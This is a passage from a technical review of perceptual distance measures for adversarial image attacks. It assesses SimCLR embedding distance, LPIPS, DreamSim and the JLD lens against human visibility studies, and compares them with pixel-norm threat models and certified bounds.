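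That calculation treats the 21 points as independent, but they come from only seven attacks, each at three bounds. If SimCLR distance understates the visibility of bent images at one bound, it probably does so at the other two. Counting each attack as a single observation (n = 7) widens the interval to about 0.28 to 0.98. This is pessimistic, since the three bounds of one attack do add some information, but the correct interval is still wider than 0.67 to 0.94. The correlation alone isn't enough to work out how much wider.

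Fisher's method also assumes that the points are a random sample from some population, and it is hard to say what that population would be. Laidlaw and colleagues picked attacks that were available in 2020. Within the same bounds, those attacks could produce quite different perturbations on classifiers that weren't trained to resist them. An interval computed from these points doesn't apply to attacks invented later.

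### A distance that ignores the images

Attack strength explains part of the correlation. Making an attack stronger makes its perturbations both easier to see and larger under almost any distance measure. Within each attack, distance and perceptibility will therefore rise together even if the distance has little to do with human vision.

A dummy distance that ignores the images provides a baseline for this correlation. It is 1 for every small bound, 2 for every medium bound and 4 for every large one, since each bound in the study is double the one before. Its correlation with the 21 perceptibility values that Laidlaw and colleagues published is r ≈ 0.83. Without ReColorAdv, the correlation is 0.90, slightly higher than the 0.892 for SimCLR distance.

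This comparison damages the case for SimCLR distance, but less than it seems to. The dummy uses the labels "small", "medium" and "large", which already line up seven attacks with different units roughly by visibility. SimCLR distance has to achieve a similar alignment from the images alone. According to Moayeri and Feizi, pixel L2 fails to do that, so the encoder does contribute something.

Still, the dummy makes it hard to count the correlation and the even spread as separate pieces of evidence. The dummy is perfectly even because it gives all seven attacks the same value at each label. Any distance that is nearly even in this way will have a correlation near 0.83, whether or not it reflects differences in visibility between attacks. At the large bound, viewers noticed 25% of the PPGD images and 75% of the recoloured ones, so a perfectly even distance would be wrong there.

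A linear fit on SimCLR distance accounts for 73% of the variance among the 21 perceptibility values, while the three labels alone can account for 69%. The two shares needn't overlap entirely, so SimCLR distance may well capture some of the differences between attacks at the same label, but a correlation of 0.854 isn't evidence that it does. Separate correlations at each label would be much more informative, though with only seven points each, they would also be very noisy.

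The improvement from leaving out ReColorAdv should also be discounted. It raises the correlation by about 0.04 for SimCLR distance and by about 0.08 for the dummy, even though the dummy has no colour training that could explain the gain. ReColorAdv is more visible than other attacks with the same label, so removing it will raise the correlation for any distance that doesn't distinguish it from them. The explanation from SimCLR's training may be correct, but the rise from 0.854 to 0.892 doesn't establish it.

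### Attacks that people notice equally often

A more telling test holds visibility fixed and compares distances. The study contains three suitable conditions:

| Attack and bound | What it does to the picture | Share who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8 | Adds fine noise | 39% |
| StAdv, 0.1 | Bends it slightly | 37% |
| ReColorAdv, 0.06 | Changes its colours | 42% |

These shares are too close to tell apart given the study's sampling error, so by step 1 of the argument the three attacks should have about the same mean SimCLR distance. Agreement can't come from varying one attack's strength, because no attack appears twice. A distance that passed this test would have put noise, bending and recolouring on one scale, which is what a defender against unforeseen attacks wants.

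Moayeri and Feizi don't discuss this comparison, and they show the 21 mean distances only in a scatter plot. Their remark about colour suggests that ReColorAdv's recolouring might get a smaller distance than equally visible noise. If so, a bound just wide enough to admit noise that 39% of viewers notice would also admit recolouring that more than 39% notice, and an attacker with a choice of methods would pick recolouring. The overall correlation could still be high, because it also covers the 18 other conditions and the easy contrast between weak and strong versions of each attack.

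### Averages and single images

Each point in the plot is an average over about 133 image pairs. Averaging smooths out differences between individual images, so the points can show a strong correlation even if the distance is nearly useless for predicting perceptibility for any one image.

As an extreme example, suppose three conditions have mean distances of 1, 2 and 3, and viewers notice 20%, 40% and 60% of the changes. Within each condition, half of the images are half a unit closer to their originals than average, and viewers notice their changes 20 percentage points more often. The other half are half a unit further away, and viewers notice their changes 20 points less often. This could happen if the closer images were mostly clear skies, where noise is easy to see. The correlation between the condition averages is 1, but within every condition the changes with smaller distances are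 more visible, and the correlation across individual images is only 0.13.

The real data is unlikely to be that extreme, but there is some evidence that image-level agreement can be poor for other distances. *SCOOTER* compared 15 metrics, including LPIPS, with the average human rating of each altered image, separately for six unrestricted attacks. The highest rank correlation was 0.459, on a colour attack called SemAdv. On the other five attacks, the best metric's correlation was between 0.10 and 0.27, and metrics that did comparatively well on one attack often did badly on another.

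Those figures probably understate how well such metrics would do on the present question. The raters judged whether a single image looked real or modified, without comparing it with its original. Each image also received only a few ratings, which adds noise and lowers the correlations. Finally, *SCOOTER* computed the correlations within one attack at a time, without varying its strength in steps, so they don't reflect how well the metrics separate weak attacks from strong ones. This last difference is also a reason to take the low numbers seriously, since the dummy distance depends on that separation for its correlation.

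The data from Laidlaw and colleagues could support a rough image-level test of SimCLR distance. Each pair has only about five answers, so its measured perceptibility can only change in steps of about 20 percentage points, and the standard error is about 22 points for a change that 39% of people notice. Splitting the 133 pairs of a condition into those with larger and those with smaller embedding distances would reduce this noise, because each half would have about 335 answers. A gap of seven or eight points between the halves would be distinguishable from chance if the answers were independent. They aren't, so the gap would need to be somewhat larger. If the changes in the larger-distance half were no easier to spot, the distance would be of little use for judging a particular image, even if average distance closely tracked average perceptibility.

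### LPIPS and pixel distance on the same data

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested LPIPS, an alternative to SimCLR distance, on the same 21 conditions. They calculated it with several networks and found that it matched human judgements best when they used an AlexNet trained in the standard way on ImageNet.

| Distance | r, all seven attacks | r, without ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS on AlexNet | 0.94 | not reported |
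| SimCLR distance | 0.854 | 0.892 |
| Dummy (1, 2, 4) | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The confidence interval for the LPIPS correlation, calculated with Fisher's method, runs from about 0.86 to 0.98 and overlaps with the interval for SimCLR distance. The two measures could still differ in how well they track perceptibility, because both correlations use the same perceptibility values and share much of their error. Testing the difference would require the correlation between the two distances, which neither paper reports. LPIPS has the higher correlation on these data, but it is hard to say how reliable the difference is.

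The 0.94 correlation for LPIPS may owe a little to luck, since it is the highest of several figures (a trained ResNet-50 came close). But LPIPS also had a harder test than SimCLR distance, because six of its 21 points come from PPGD and LPA, which search for adversarial images within a bound on LPIPS, measured with the same AlexNet. No attack targeted SimCLR distance in this way. Those six points also hint that a distance can misjudge visibility when attacks are optimized against it. Viewers noticed LPA at a bound of 0.5 about as often as PPGD at a bound of 1 (27% and 25%). If both attacks used their full bounds, LPIPS assigned one of two about equally visible perturbations twice the distance of the other, even though its correlation over all 21 conditions was 0.94.

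Moayeri and Feizi write that the correlations for pixel L2 and LPIPS are both "comparable" to the one for SimCLR distance, citing Laidlaw and colleagues. But Laidlaw and colleagues stress the gap between LPIPS and pixel L2. In their comparison, LPIPS beats pixel L2 even when its network has random, untrained weights. They show the L2 correlation as a bar in a chart without printing its value. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, which comes with a separate database of human ratings, goes further and states that pixel norms do not correlate with human judgement.

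Pixel L2 distance tracks visibility reasonably well for noise. The study's three L-infinity bounds allow L2 norms of at most 776, 1,552 and 3,104 on images of this size, while the L2 attacks have bounds of 600, 1,200 and 2,400. If the L-infinity attacks came near their maximum, the L2 attacks were somewhat smaller and somewhat more visible at each level, but visibility rises with the norm in much the same way for both. Pixel L2 works less well when the comparison includes bent and recoloured images.

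If "comparable" is nevertheless right, SimCLR distance has about the same r as pixel L2, the measure it is supposed to improve on. Hardly anyone regards pixel L2 as a strong proxy for what people can see, so an r of that size can't show that SimCLR distance is one. The case for SimCLR distance would have to rest on the even spread across attack types, which is supported only by a plot. If "comparable" overstates pixel L2's correlation, the results do favour SimCLR distance over pixel L2, but the same comparison puts LPIPS ahead of both.

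Nobody appears to have repeated the analysis on these data with a newer encoder such as DINO, CLIP or a masked autoencoder. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) recounts comparisons between such encoders and people, but these used forced-choice questions about similarity and different images. *PRIME* (2021), a paper on making classifiers robust to everyday corruptions such as blur, is the closest thing to a follow-up for SimCLR itself. It used cosine distance under SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR, to measure how closely artificial distortions resemble real corruptions, and reports that smaller distances typically went with closer visual similarity. The researchers based this on their own impression of some example images, none of which came from an attack.

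A rerun would take little effort, since the code repository *perceptual-advex* links to the study data and an encoder can process 2,800 pairs of images in minutes. Publishing just the 21 mean distances in a table would be enough to check whether noise, bending and recolouring that people notice equally often get equal distances.

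## Evidence from later encoders and other human judgements

The SimCLR correlation comes from 21 averages in one study, but researchers have compared other encoders with much larger collections of human judgements. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, the 2018 paper that introduced LPIPS, was the earliest of these comparisons to include self-supervised networks on a large scale. These networks had learned without labels, by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, predicting some colour channels from others, picking out moving objects in video, or generating images.

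On the paper's forced-choice task, pixel L2 distance agreed with people's answers 63.2% of the time, averaged over six test sets. Three networks trained to classify images scored between 67.0% and 68.9%, and the self-supervised networks did about as well without training labels. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so both kinds of trained network closed roughly half the gap between pixel distance and human agreement. Networks with random weights scored little better than pixel distance, which suggests that the improvement came mostly from training.

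This supports the general idea behind Moayeri and Feizi's proposal more than the proposal itself, because the 2018 distances, like LPIPS, use several layers rather than only the final embedding.

The same experiments tested whether human judgements improve such a distance. Fitting LPIPS's channel weights to people's choices helped on the distortions used for fitting. On the outputs of real image-processing software, the gain was only 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and retraining the whole network on those choices made the distance worse there. Fitting a distance to human judgements of one family of distortions can thus improve it on that family without improving it on another.

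### What the human datasets measure

The 2018 judgements form a dataset called BAPPS, which contains about 484,000 judgements according to *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). Later work also uses NIGHTS, a set of 20,019 image triplets, and two databases of graded distortions, TID2013 and KADID-10k.

| Dataset | What changes in the image | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| BAPPS, forced choice | Noise, blur, compression, network artefacts, software outputs | Which of two small patches is closer to the original |
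| BAPPS, same-different | Conventional distortions and network artefacts | Whether two patches are the same |
| NIGHTS | Content and appearance, in newly generated variations | Which of two images is more like a reference |
| TID2013 | 24 distortions at five levels, on 25 photographs | How good the distorted image looks |
| KADID-10k | 25 distortions at five levels | How degraded the distorted image looks |

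Only the same-different part of BAPPS directly tests whether people detect a change. To score a distance on it, researchers sort the pairs by distance and check whether the pairs that people called "same" come first. Even if a distance gets a perfect score, we still don't know the value at which changes become visible. Viewers also noticed the change in 72% of the distorted pairs, so most of the changes weren't faint.

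NIGHTS is the least relevant to faint changes. Its variations differ visibly from the reference, and people compare them by weighing features such as layout, pose and colour against each other, which is often called mid-level similarity. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) nevertheless classes it as fine-grained, lower-level similarity, because it contrasts NIGHTS with a dataset about what objects mean. Same-different answers were also collected for NIGHTS, but they had not been released when *LipSim* used the dataset in 2023.

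TID2013 and KADID-10k fall in between. Their mildest distortion levels are closer to an attacker's perturbations, but a viewer can give a high quality score to an image whose distortion is clearly visible. Their strongest levels are far stronger than the attacks in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues. Two of the strongest distortions of one TID2013 photograph change its pixel values by about 21 or 22 (root mean square) on the 0–255 scale, whereas the largest L-infinity bound in that study was 8. A correlation across all five levels therefore depends heavily on telling mild damage from severe damage.

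*Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) compared the range of colours that an encoder treats as the same with the range that people can't tell apart. The score is the area the two ranges share divided by the total area they cover together, so 1 is a perfect match. Self-supervised encoders generally did best, but the highest score, from AIM-v2, an encoder trained with language, was only about 0.22. If the two ranges were equally large, about 36% of each range would overlap the other at that score. The score doesn't show whether an encoder is too sensitive or too tolerant, which a defender would need to know.

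### DreamSim and encoders without tuning

DreamSim, the distance that *LipSim* attacked, combines the encoders DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. It joins the three encoders' embeddings of each image into one vector and uses the cosine distance between vectors. The encoders were then fine-tuned on the choices in NIGHTS, where people judged which of two variations was closer to a reference image. Training moved the chosen variation's embedding closer to the reference's than the other variation's was.

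This tuning improves agreement on NIGHTS, as expected. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) found mixed results on a different set of similarity judgements, which covered animals, fruit and vegetables.

Results on graded distortions are uneven too. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, computed rank correlations between many distances and human scores on four similar databases (TID2013, KADID-10k, CSIQ and LIVE). DreamSim averaged 0.871 and MS-SSIM, a hand-written formula from 2003, averaged 0.869, which is practically the same. On PIPAL, which contains the outputs of image-restoration software and image generators, DreamSim reached 0.759 and MS-SSIM only 0.491. So the tuning may help when the images resemble generated variations. It is hard to predict from either result how DreamSim would rank adversarial noise.

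Untuned encoders do reasonably well on the same kind of data. *Foundation Models Boost Low-Level Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2024) tested cosine distance on final embeddings and on intermediate features, the activations inside the network. The results are given as rank correlations with human scores.

| Encoder, no tuning | TID2013, embedding | TID2013, intermediate | PIPAL, embedding | PIPAL, intermediate |
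|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 0.518 | 0.604 | 0.320 | 0.581 |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 0.693 | 0.758 | 0.531 | 0.623 |
| DINO (ViT-B) | 0.783 | 0.786 | 0.622 | 0.637 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B) | 0.727 | 0.722 | 0.514 | 0.573 |

DINO has the best embedding in the table, ahead of CLIP and its own successor, DINOv2. These correlations are over individual images, so they avoid the problem that averaging creates for the SimCLR figure, but they still mix weak and strong distortions.

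The paper also reports correlations after shifting each distorted image sideways by 1% before comparing it with the original. On PIPAL, the shift reduced the correlation for pixel error from 0.407 to −0.079, but the correlation for DINO's embedding fell only from 0.622 to 0.597. This is the best quantitative support so far for the claim that embeddings are much less sensitive to small shifts than pixel norms are.

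Euclidean distance, which Moayeri and Feizi use, can give very different results from cosine distance. With intermediate features from CLIP's ConvNeXt network, the rank correlation on PIPAL was 0.581 for cosine distance and 0.137 for Euclidean distance. The two correlations were almost equal for DINO. Results for one combination of encoder and distance are therefore weak evidence about another, and SimCLR was not tested.

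### The choice of layer

*Foundation Models Boost Low-Level Perceptual Similarity Metrics* concludes that intermediate features beat embeddings for every model, and calls the improvement especially significant for DINO. Its results are less consistent. On unshifted TID2013 images, DINOv2's embedding does slightly better than its intermediate features, and on PIPAL, DINO gains less than any other encoder. The CLIP networks gain much more.

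Saini and colleagues describe in more detail what the layers contribute. They use DINOv2-S, the small version of DINOv2, without changing its weights. This vision transformer cuts an image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns the 588 values in each patch into a vector of 384 numbers, called a token. The tokens then pass through twelve blocks in turn, and each block updates every token with information from the other tokens. An extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch and summarises the whole image.

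A 224 by 224 pixel image has 256 patches, each with a token of 384 numbers, so the patch tokens after block 1 contain 98,304 numbers, while the final class token contains only 384. After one block, a patch has exchanged information with the others only once, and its token still describes mostly its own pixels. Later blocks combine patches into descriptions of larger things. DINO-style training rewards outputs that stay the same under cropping and colour changes, so fine detail that doesn't help keep them the same can be lost in these blocks.

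Early tokens have the opposite weakness, in that they respond to nearly every change in the image, including many that later layers discard and that people apparently care little about. On TID2013, the rank correlation with human scores is 0.742 for the output tokens and 0.784 for the raw block-1 tokens. Saini and colleagues' Jacobian Lens Distance (JLD) raises this to 0.850 by using the end of the network to determine which changes in the early tokens count.

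They fit the lens as follows:

1. Pass an ordinary, undistorted image through the encoder. Write $h_t$ for the token of patch $t$ after block 1 and $z$ for the final class token.
2. Work out how $z$ responds to small changes in $h_t$. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial z / \partial h_t$ is a table of 384 by 384 slopes. If the token moves by a small amount $\delta$, the output moves by about $J_t\delta$.
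3. Square the length of this response, which gives $\delta^\top J_t^\top J_t\,\delta$. Averaging the matrix in the middle over all patches and many images gives

$$M = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J].$$

4. Find the eigenvectors of $M$. These are 384 directions at right angles to each other, which can be sorted by how strongly the output responds to a change along them. Keep the top 64 as the columns of a matrix $U$.

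To compare two images, subtract their block-1 tokens patch by patch, keep only the part of each difference that lies along the 64 directions, and take the root mean square over the $N$ patches:

$$D_{\mathrm{lens}}(x,x') = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \big\|U^\top\big(h_t(x)-h_t(x')\big)\big\|^2}.$$

A token with just two numbers shows what this does. Suppose the output changes by 3 for each unit of the first number and by 0.1 for each unit of the second. Then

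$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix},$$

and a lens with one direction keeps only the first number. If noise moves the token by (0.2, 2) and compression moves it by (1, 0), the raw distances are about 2.01 and 1, so noise looks like the greater change. Through the lens the distances are 0.2 and 1, and the order reverses.

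Step 3 squares the responses before averaging because they could otherwise cancel. A direction that moves the output by +3 in one image and −3 in another has an average effect of zero, even though the output is very sensitive to it. Saini and colleagues avoid writing out the Jacobians by sending random vectors backwards through the network, which gives an unbiased estimate of $M$ from 100 unlabelled images in about 35 seconds.

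The 64 directions account for 76.5% of the total sensitivity in $M$. The lens gives them equal weight and drops the other 320, so "weighting" here means keeping a direction or dropping it. Using the exact sensitivities as weights matched human judgements less well.

One photograph in TID2013 shows the effect on real distortions. Heavy JPEG compression and heavy colour noise change its pixels by almost the same amount, but people rated the compressed version 1.66 out of 9 for quality and the noisy one 4.47. The lens keeps 14.3% of the squared change in the tokens from compression and 6.4% of that from noise. The full JLD is four times larger for compression than for noise.

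Across the four databases, 64 random directions give the same mean correlation as all 384 (0.772), so reducing the number of directions doesn't explain the improvement. The 64 directions along which tokens vary most give 0.851, and the lens gives 0.905. The full JLD also blurs the colours slightly before encoding and adds half the cosine distance between the class tokens, which raises the mean to 0.926.

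Early features are not always better. The figures of 0.784 and 0.850 are for images with a short side of 256 pixels. At 512 pixels, the raw block-1 tokens drop to 0.656, while the lens stays at 0.845. At the original image size, the class token alone scores 0.748 on TID2013 and the raw block-1 tokens score 0.660, below even pixel error at 0.687. An early layer keeps the detail, but the measure still needs a way to separate the changes that matter from those that don't.

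A smaller network gave a similar result. *From Images to Perception* (2025) trained PerceptNet, a model built to imitate the stages of human vision, to reconstruct images without using any human judgements. The model agreed most closely with people at the stage that corresponds to V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

### Human ratings and the selection of layers

Human judgements were used to choose JLD's settings, though not to fit its lens. The block, the number of directions and the weight of the class-token term were chosen by testing 245 configurations on CSIQ and part of KADID-10k. TID2013 influenced the decision to blur the colours.

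This selection explains little of the gain. Compared with raw block-1 tokens, the lens raises the correlation from 0.859 to 0.942 on LIVE and from 0.727 to 0.866 on the remaining KADID-10k images, none of which were used for selection. The method also helped with all 14 encoders that Saini and colleagues tried, after they selected a block and a number of directions for each. On the images used for selection, it raised the correlation from 0.791 to 0.884 for a masked autoencoder and from 0.726 to 0.828 for CLIP.

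Even without a lens, the masked autoencoder's best layer (0.833) scored higher than the best layers of CLIP (0.787) and a DINOv2 of the same size (0.804). The masked autoencoder was trained to fill in missing pixels, which rewards keeping detail, but the encoders differ in too many other ways to credit the training task alone.

Best-layer scores generally somewhat overstate how well an encoder agrees with people. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) likewise picks the layer of each encoder that correlates best with people on each task, and acknowledges that this favours the encoders. Choosing a layer this way for adversarial perturbations would require human judgements of such perturbations, because the best layer for blur and JPEG compression may not be the best for an attack.

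### Training that lowers agreement

The 2018 experiments suggested that networks that are better at classifying images also measure similarity better. Among AlexNet-like networks, forced-choice scores had a correlation of 0.640 with classification performance. But *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later evidence that, among stronger models, perceptual scores can fall as classification improves.

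Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?*, tested how well embedding distance matches human judgement in vision transformers from a public collection of over 50,000 models. They measured the Euclidean distance between the encoder outputs for each original and distorted image in TID2013, and compared the ranking of those distances with the human scores. Agreement was lower for larger models, for models trained more times on each image, and for models trained with stronger data augmentation. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number, counting repeats, stayed the same.

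All of these models were supervised classifiers, so the results may not apply to SimCLR. The finding about augmentation is still a concern, because SimCLR has to give the altered copies of an image similar vectors, whereas a classifier only has to give them the same label. One would therefore expect strong augmentation to erase at least as much visible detail in SimCLR, but this study doesn't test that. Model size seems to matter less for self-supervised encoders. In the comparison by Saini and colleagues, the best raw layers of four DINOv2 models score 0.807, 0.804, 0.829 and 0.795, from smallest to largest.

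### From ordinary distortions to adversarial perturbations

These results make it more plausible that a distance from a self-supervised encoder can rank changes by how visible they are. Some also remove an objection to the SimCLR correlation, which a dummy distance based only on attack strength could nearly match. Saini and colleagues collected 24,623 pairs of distorted images in which both versions of a photograph have almost the same pixel error. Pixel error can't separate such pairs, and it matched people's judgements 48.7% of the time. LPIPS, calculated with a VGG network, matched them 65.3% of the time and JLD 76.0%, so both distances measure something about visibility beyond the size of the change.

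JLD also partly captures how visibility depends on the background. When Saini and colleagues added faint stripes to small regions of a photograph, JLD responded 2.3 times as strongly in the smoothest quarter of the regions as in the most textured quarter. A fixed bound on JLD would therefore allow stronger changes in gravel than in a clear sky, as a defender would want. However, its sensitivity peaks at coarser patterns than human sensitivity does. It also gives too little weight to colour shifts, which is a problem when bounding attacks like ReColorAdv.

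But the distortions in these datasets are mostly blur, noise, compression, colour changes and artefacts from image software. Nobody found them by searching for errors in the encoder under test, as an attacker would.

Saini and colleagues ran a mild version of such a search on KADID-10k. They took groups of about 162 images with nearly equal JLD and picked the two images in each group that differed most according to a rival distance, DISTS. In six of nine groups, people significantly preferred the image with the smaller DISTS distance from its original. An attacker who can adjust 150,528 pixel values can choose from far more than 162 images.

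The lens reduces each patch's 588 pixel values to 64 numbers, so, to a first approximation, an attacker can move the pixels in at least 89% of the possible directions without changing the lens term. Saini and colleagues warn that optimising directly against the lens can exploit this.

They also built perturbations for eight photographs with a root-mean-square change of about 2.5 levels per pixel value. Those designed to maximise the lens distance had a lens distance 134 times that of random perturbations of the same size, but an LPIPS distance only 1.23 times as high. Those designed to keep the lens distance low had a lens distance 1.23 times that of random perturbations, but an LPIPS distance 14.5 times as high. Nobody tested with viewers which distance was closer to human judgement. At least one must be a very inaccurate measure of how visible these perturbations are, even though both correlate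 with human scores on ordinary distortions.

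## Norm bounds and perceptual-distance bounds compared

A threat model meant to limit an attacker to invisible changes should include all the changes people can't see, because any it leaves out will go undefended, and exclude those they can. A computer also has to be able to search it, because training and testing both involve looking for the worst image the attacker may submit. A distance can rank blur and compression in the same order as people do and still do poorly on any of these requirements.

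*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) treats the first two requirements as logical conditions. A bound is necessary for similarity if every image that looks like the original lies within it, and sufficient if every image within it looks like the original. If a bound isn't necessary, a classifier trained on images within it may fail on inconspicuous images outside it. If it isn't sufficient, training can teach the classifier to keep the original label on an image that people would label differently.

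### Where pixel norms fail

Two images can look alike even when the norm of their difference is large, as the one-pixel shift of a photograph showed. Sharif and colleagues report distances for two 32 by 32 pixel images from earlier research, a dog and a horse, which a classifier labelled "cat" and "truck" after slight shifts or rotations. With pixel values from 0 to 1, each altered image is at least 15.83 from its original in L2 norm, out of a possible 55.43, and at least 0.87 in L-infinity norm, out of a possible 1. Classifiers trained against norm-bounded attacks do not withstand such transformations.

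Enlarging the norm bound to fix this would also admit changes that people see easily. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out that images at the same distance from an original include some that obviously differ from it and some that take viewers a long time to tell apart. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, viewers noticed L-infinity attacks with a bound of 8 in 39% of pairs and L2 attacks with a bound of 2,400 in 51%, even though the L-infinity bound allows L2 norms of up to about 3,100. An L-infinity attack would have to leave about 40% of the values unchanged to get down to an L2 norm of 2,400.

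To test whether a small norm is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people to assign one of ten labels to small images. For each of three norms, one group saw unaltered images, a second saw ordinary adversarial images made to fool a network, and a third saw images at a similar distance made to fool people as well.

For the L0 norm, which counts changed pixels, a member of the team redrew 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible (4.48% on average, against 4.90% for the ordinary attack). For L2 and L-infinity, the study used software to alter 100 small photographs. The software steered the misleading images towards low structural similarity (SSIM), a formula that compares brightness, contrast and pattern, and the ordinary ones towards high SSIM. The table shows how often people chose the right label.

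| Norm | Size of change | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4–5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The last two columns have practically the same norm in each row, so the norm can't explain why people did so much worse on the misleading images.

Participants named what they saw and did not look for differences, so the study can show that a bound allows visible changes but not that it prevents them. Someone who reads an altered 4 as a 9 is looking at a visibly different image, but someone who still reads it as a 4 may also see the alteration.

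The bounds were also large. An L-infinity bound of 0.1 is about 25 levels on the 0–255 scale, three times the largest that Laidlaw and colleagues used. An L2 norm of 6 spread evenly over such a small photograph is about 28 levels per value. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people at lower thresholds. At an L-infinity bound of 2 levels, viewers' "different" answers barely exceeded their false alarms, so a pixel norm that tight excludes visible changes very well, but it also excludes many invisible ones.

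Combining several norms doesn't help much. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (Hameed and György, 2021) shows two altered versions of a handwritten 3 whose changes have almost identical L1, L2 and L-infinity norms (L1 is the sum of the absolute differences). Hameed and György judge one to be nearly destroyed and the other easy to read. Requiring all three norms to be small would accept both images or reject both.

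Some norms do better than others, though. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) compares the nearest pairs of handwritten digits from different classes. The nearest pair under L1 is a 7 and a 9, which are only 3.21 apart in L2 norm but differ by 0.996 at some pixel. A perturbation within an L-infinity bound of 0.3, which Hameed and György used to train a digit classifier, can't turn one into the other, even though the bound allows L2 norms of up to 8.4. The case is less clear for photographs, since *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can greatly change what people see, even when the perturbation's norm is small.

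### A test of every pixel norm at once

One might still hope that some norm other than the usual ones fits human vision. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, found a way to test all of them together. The general pixel norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

which is the L2 norm for $p = 2$ and approaches the L-infinity norm as $p$ grows. If a perturbation moves exactly $s$ values by $a$ levels each, the norm is $a\,s^{1/p}$. Two perturbations with the same $s$ and the same $a$ therefore have the same norm whatever $p$ is. If any pixel norm matched human vision, both would become visible at the same $a$.

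Sen and colleagues had participants press an arrow key to strengthen a perturbation one level at a time, and stop when the picture first looked different from the original. They kept the answers of the 42 people, out of 68, who passed their attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, the median participant needed 62 levels to notice a change to 288 red values scattered at random, but only 37 when the 288 values lay around the eyes.

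In a photograph of a panda, participants noticed a change to a central square at a median of 6 levels, but noticed a change to the entire picture only at 9.5. The square may have been easier to see because its edges stood out against the black and white fur. Pixel norms cannot capture this difference, because no pixel norm gets smaller when more values change by the same amount.

The study also measured how far apart images with just-noticeable changes are under different distance metrics. Each row below compares two changes that participants found equally hard to see in the same photograph. FGSM is the one-step method that made a classifier label the panda a "gibbon", and PGD (projected gradient descent) repeats smaller steps of a similar kind.

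| Distance | Larger | Smaller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | FGSM noise: 1,068,581 | 96 scattered pixels: 8,928 | 120 |
| L2 | Whole picture: 4,402 | PGD noise: 1,049 | 4.2 |
| L-infinity | Small box: 35 | Large box: 12 | 2.9 |
| Inception V3 embedding, Euclidean | PGD noise: 13.6 | 288 scattered red values: 1.8 | 7.6 |

Sen and colleagues picked these pairs to show mismatches, so the ratios don't rank the distances. To rank the distances, they compared how much each one varied across all the just-noticeable images of a photograph. The 3-norm varied least, though still considerably, and the embedding distances varied more.

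This result goes against the expectation that an embedding would do better than pixels, but the test was hard. Inception V3 is a supervised classifier, and the FGSM and PGD noise was made to fool it, so its embedding was likely to move a long way. An encoder that had not been attacked might have given the noise and the scattered dots more similar distances.

Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) report that norms do not relate linearly to perceptibility either. This matters less for a bound than for a correlation, because a defender can choose a safe limit whatever the shape of the curve along which visibility rises, as long as all perturbations follow the same curve. The example of the cat's eyes shows that they do not all follow the same curve.

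### The case for pixel norms

Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, though there are better reasons to use pixel norms.

Most attacks alternate between a step that increases the classifier's error and a projection that moves the image to the nearest permitted one. With a pixel norm, the projection is exact and takes one line of code. Suppose four pixels have changed by 3, 0, −4 and 0. An L-infinity bound of 3 cuts the −4 to −3 and leaves the rest unchanged. An L2 bound of 2.5 halves all four differences, because their L2 norm is 5.

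Norm bounds are also reproducible, since an L-infinity bound of 8 levels means the same in every paper. To interpret an LPIPS bound of 0.5, a reader needs to know the network, its weights, the layers and the version of the formula. Laidlaw and colleagues report that distances computed with AlexNet tend to be about twice those computed with a ResNet-50.

Finally, norms lend themselves to certificates, which are proofs that no image within the bound changes the classifier's output. The simplest case is a classifier that computes a score $w \cdot x + b$ and chooses between two classes by its sign. An attacker with an L-infinity bound can do no worse than move every pixel by $\epsilon$ against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by

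$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

If a linear classifier has weights of 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, changing each pixel by at most 4 levels can change its score by at most 2.8. An image with a score of 3 is therefore safe from every attack within the bound, including attacks not yet invented. For a deep network, the calculation has to be carried through every layer and usually gets looser along the way, but it starts from a simple range for each pixel. The set of images within an LPIPS bound has no such simple description, so certifying a classifier on it is much harder unless the distance was designed for the purpose.

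A certificate proves that the classifier's output stays the same for every perturbation within its bound. It doesn't show whether a person would notice those perturbations, so its relevance depends on how the bound is chosen.

### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues accept a harder computation in the hope of a better match with human vision. Their neural perceptual threat model lets the attacker submit any $x'$ with

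$$\|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon,$$

where $\phi$ is the long LPIPS vector. The network behind $\phi$ can be the classifier under attack, which they call self-bounded, or a separate one, which they call externally bounded. They test all classifiers with the same external AlexNet, since a self-bounded limit would mean something different for every classifier.

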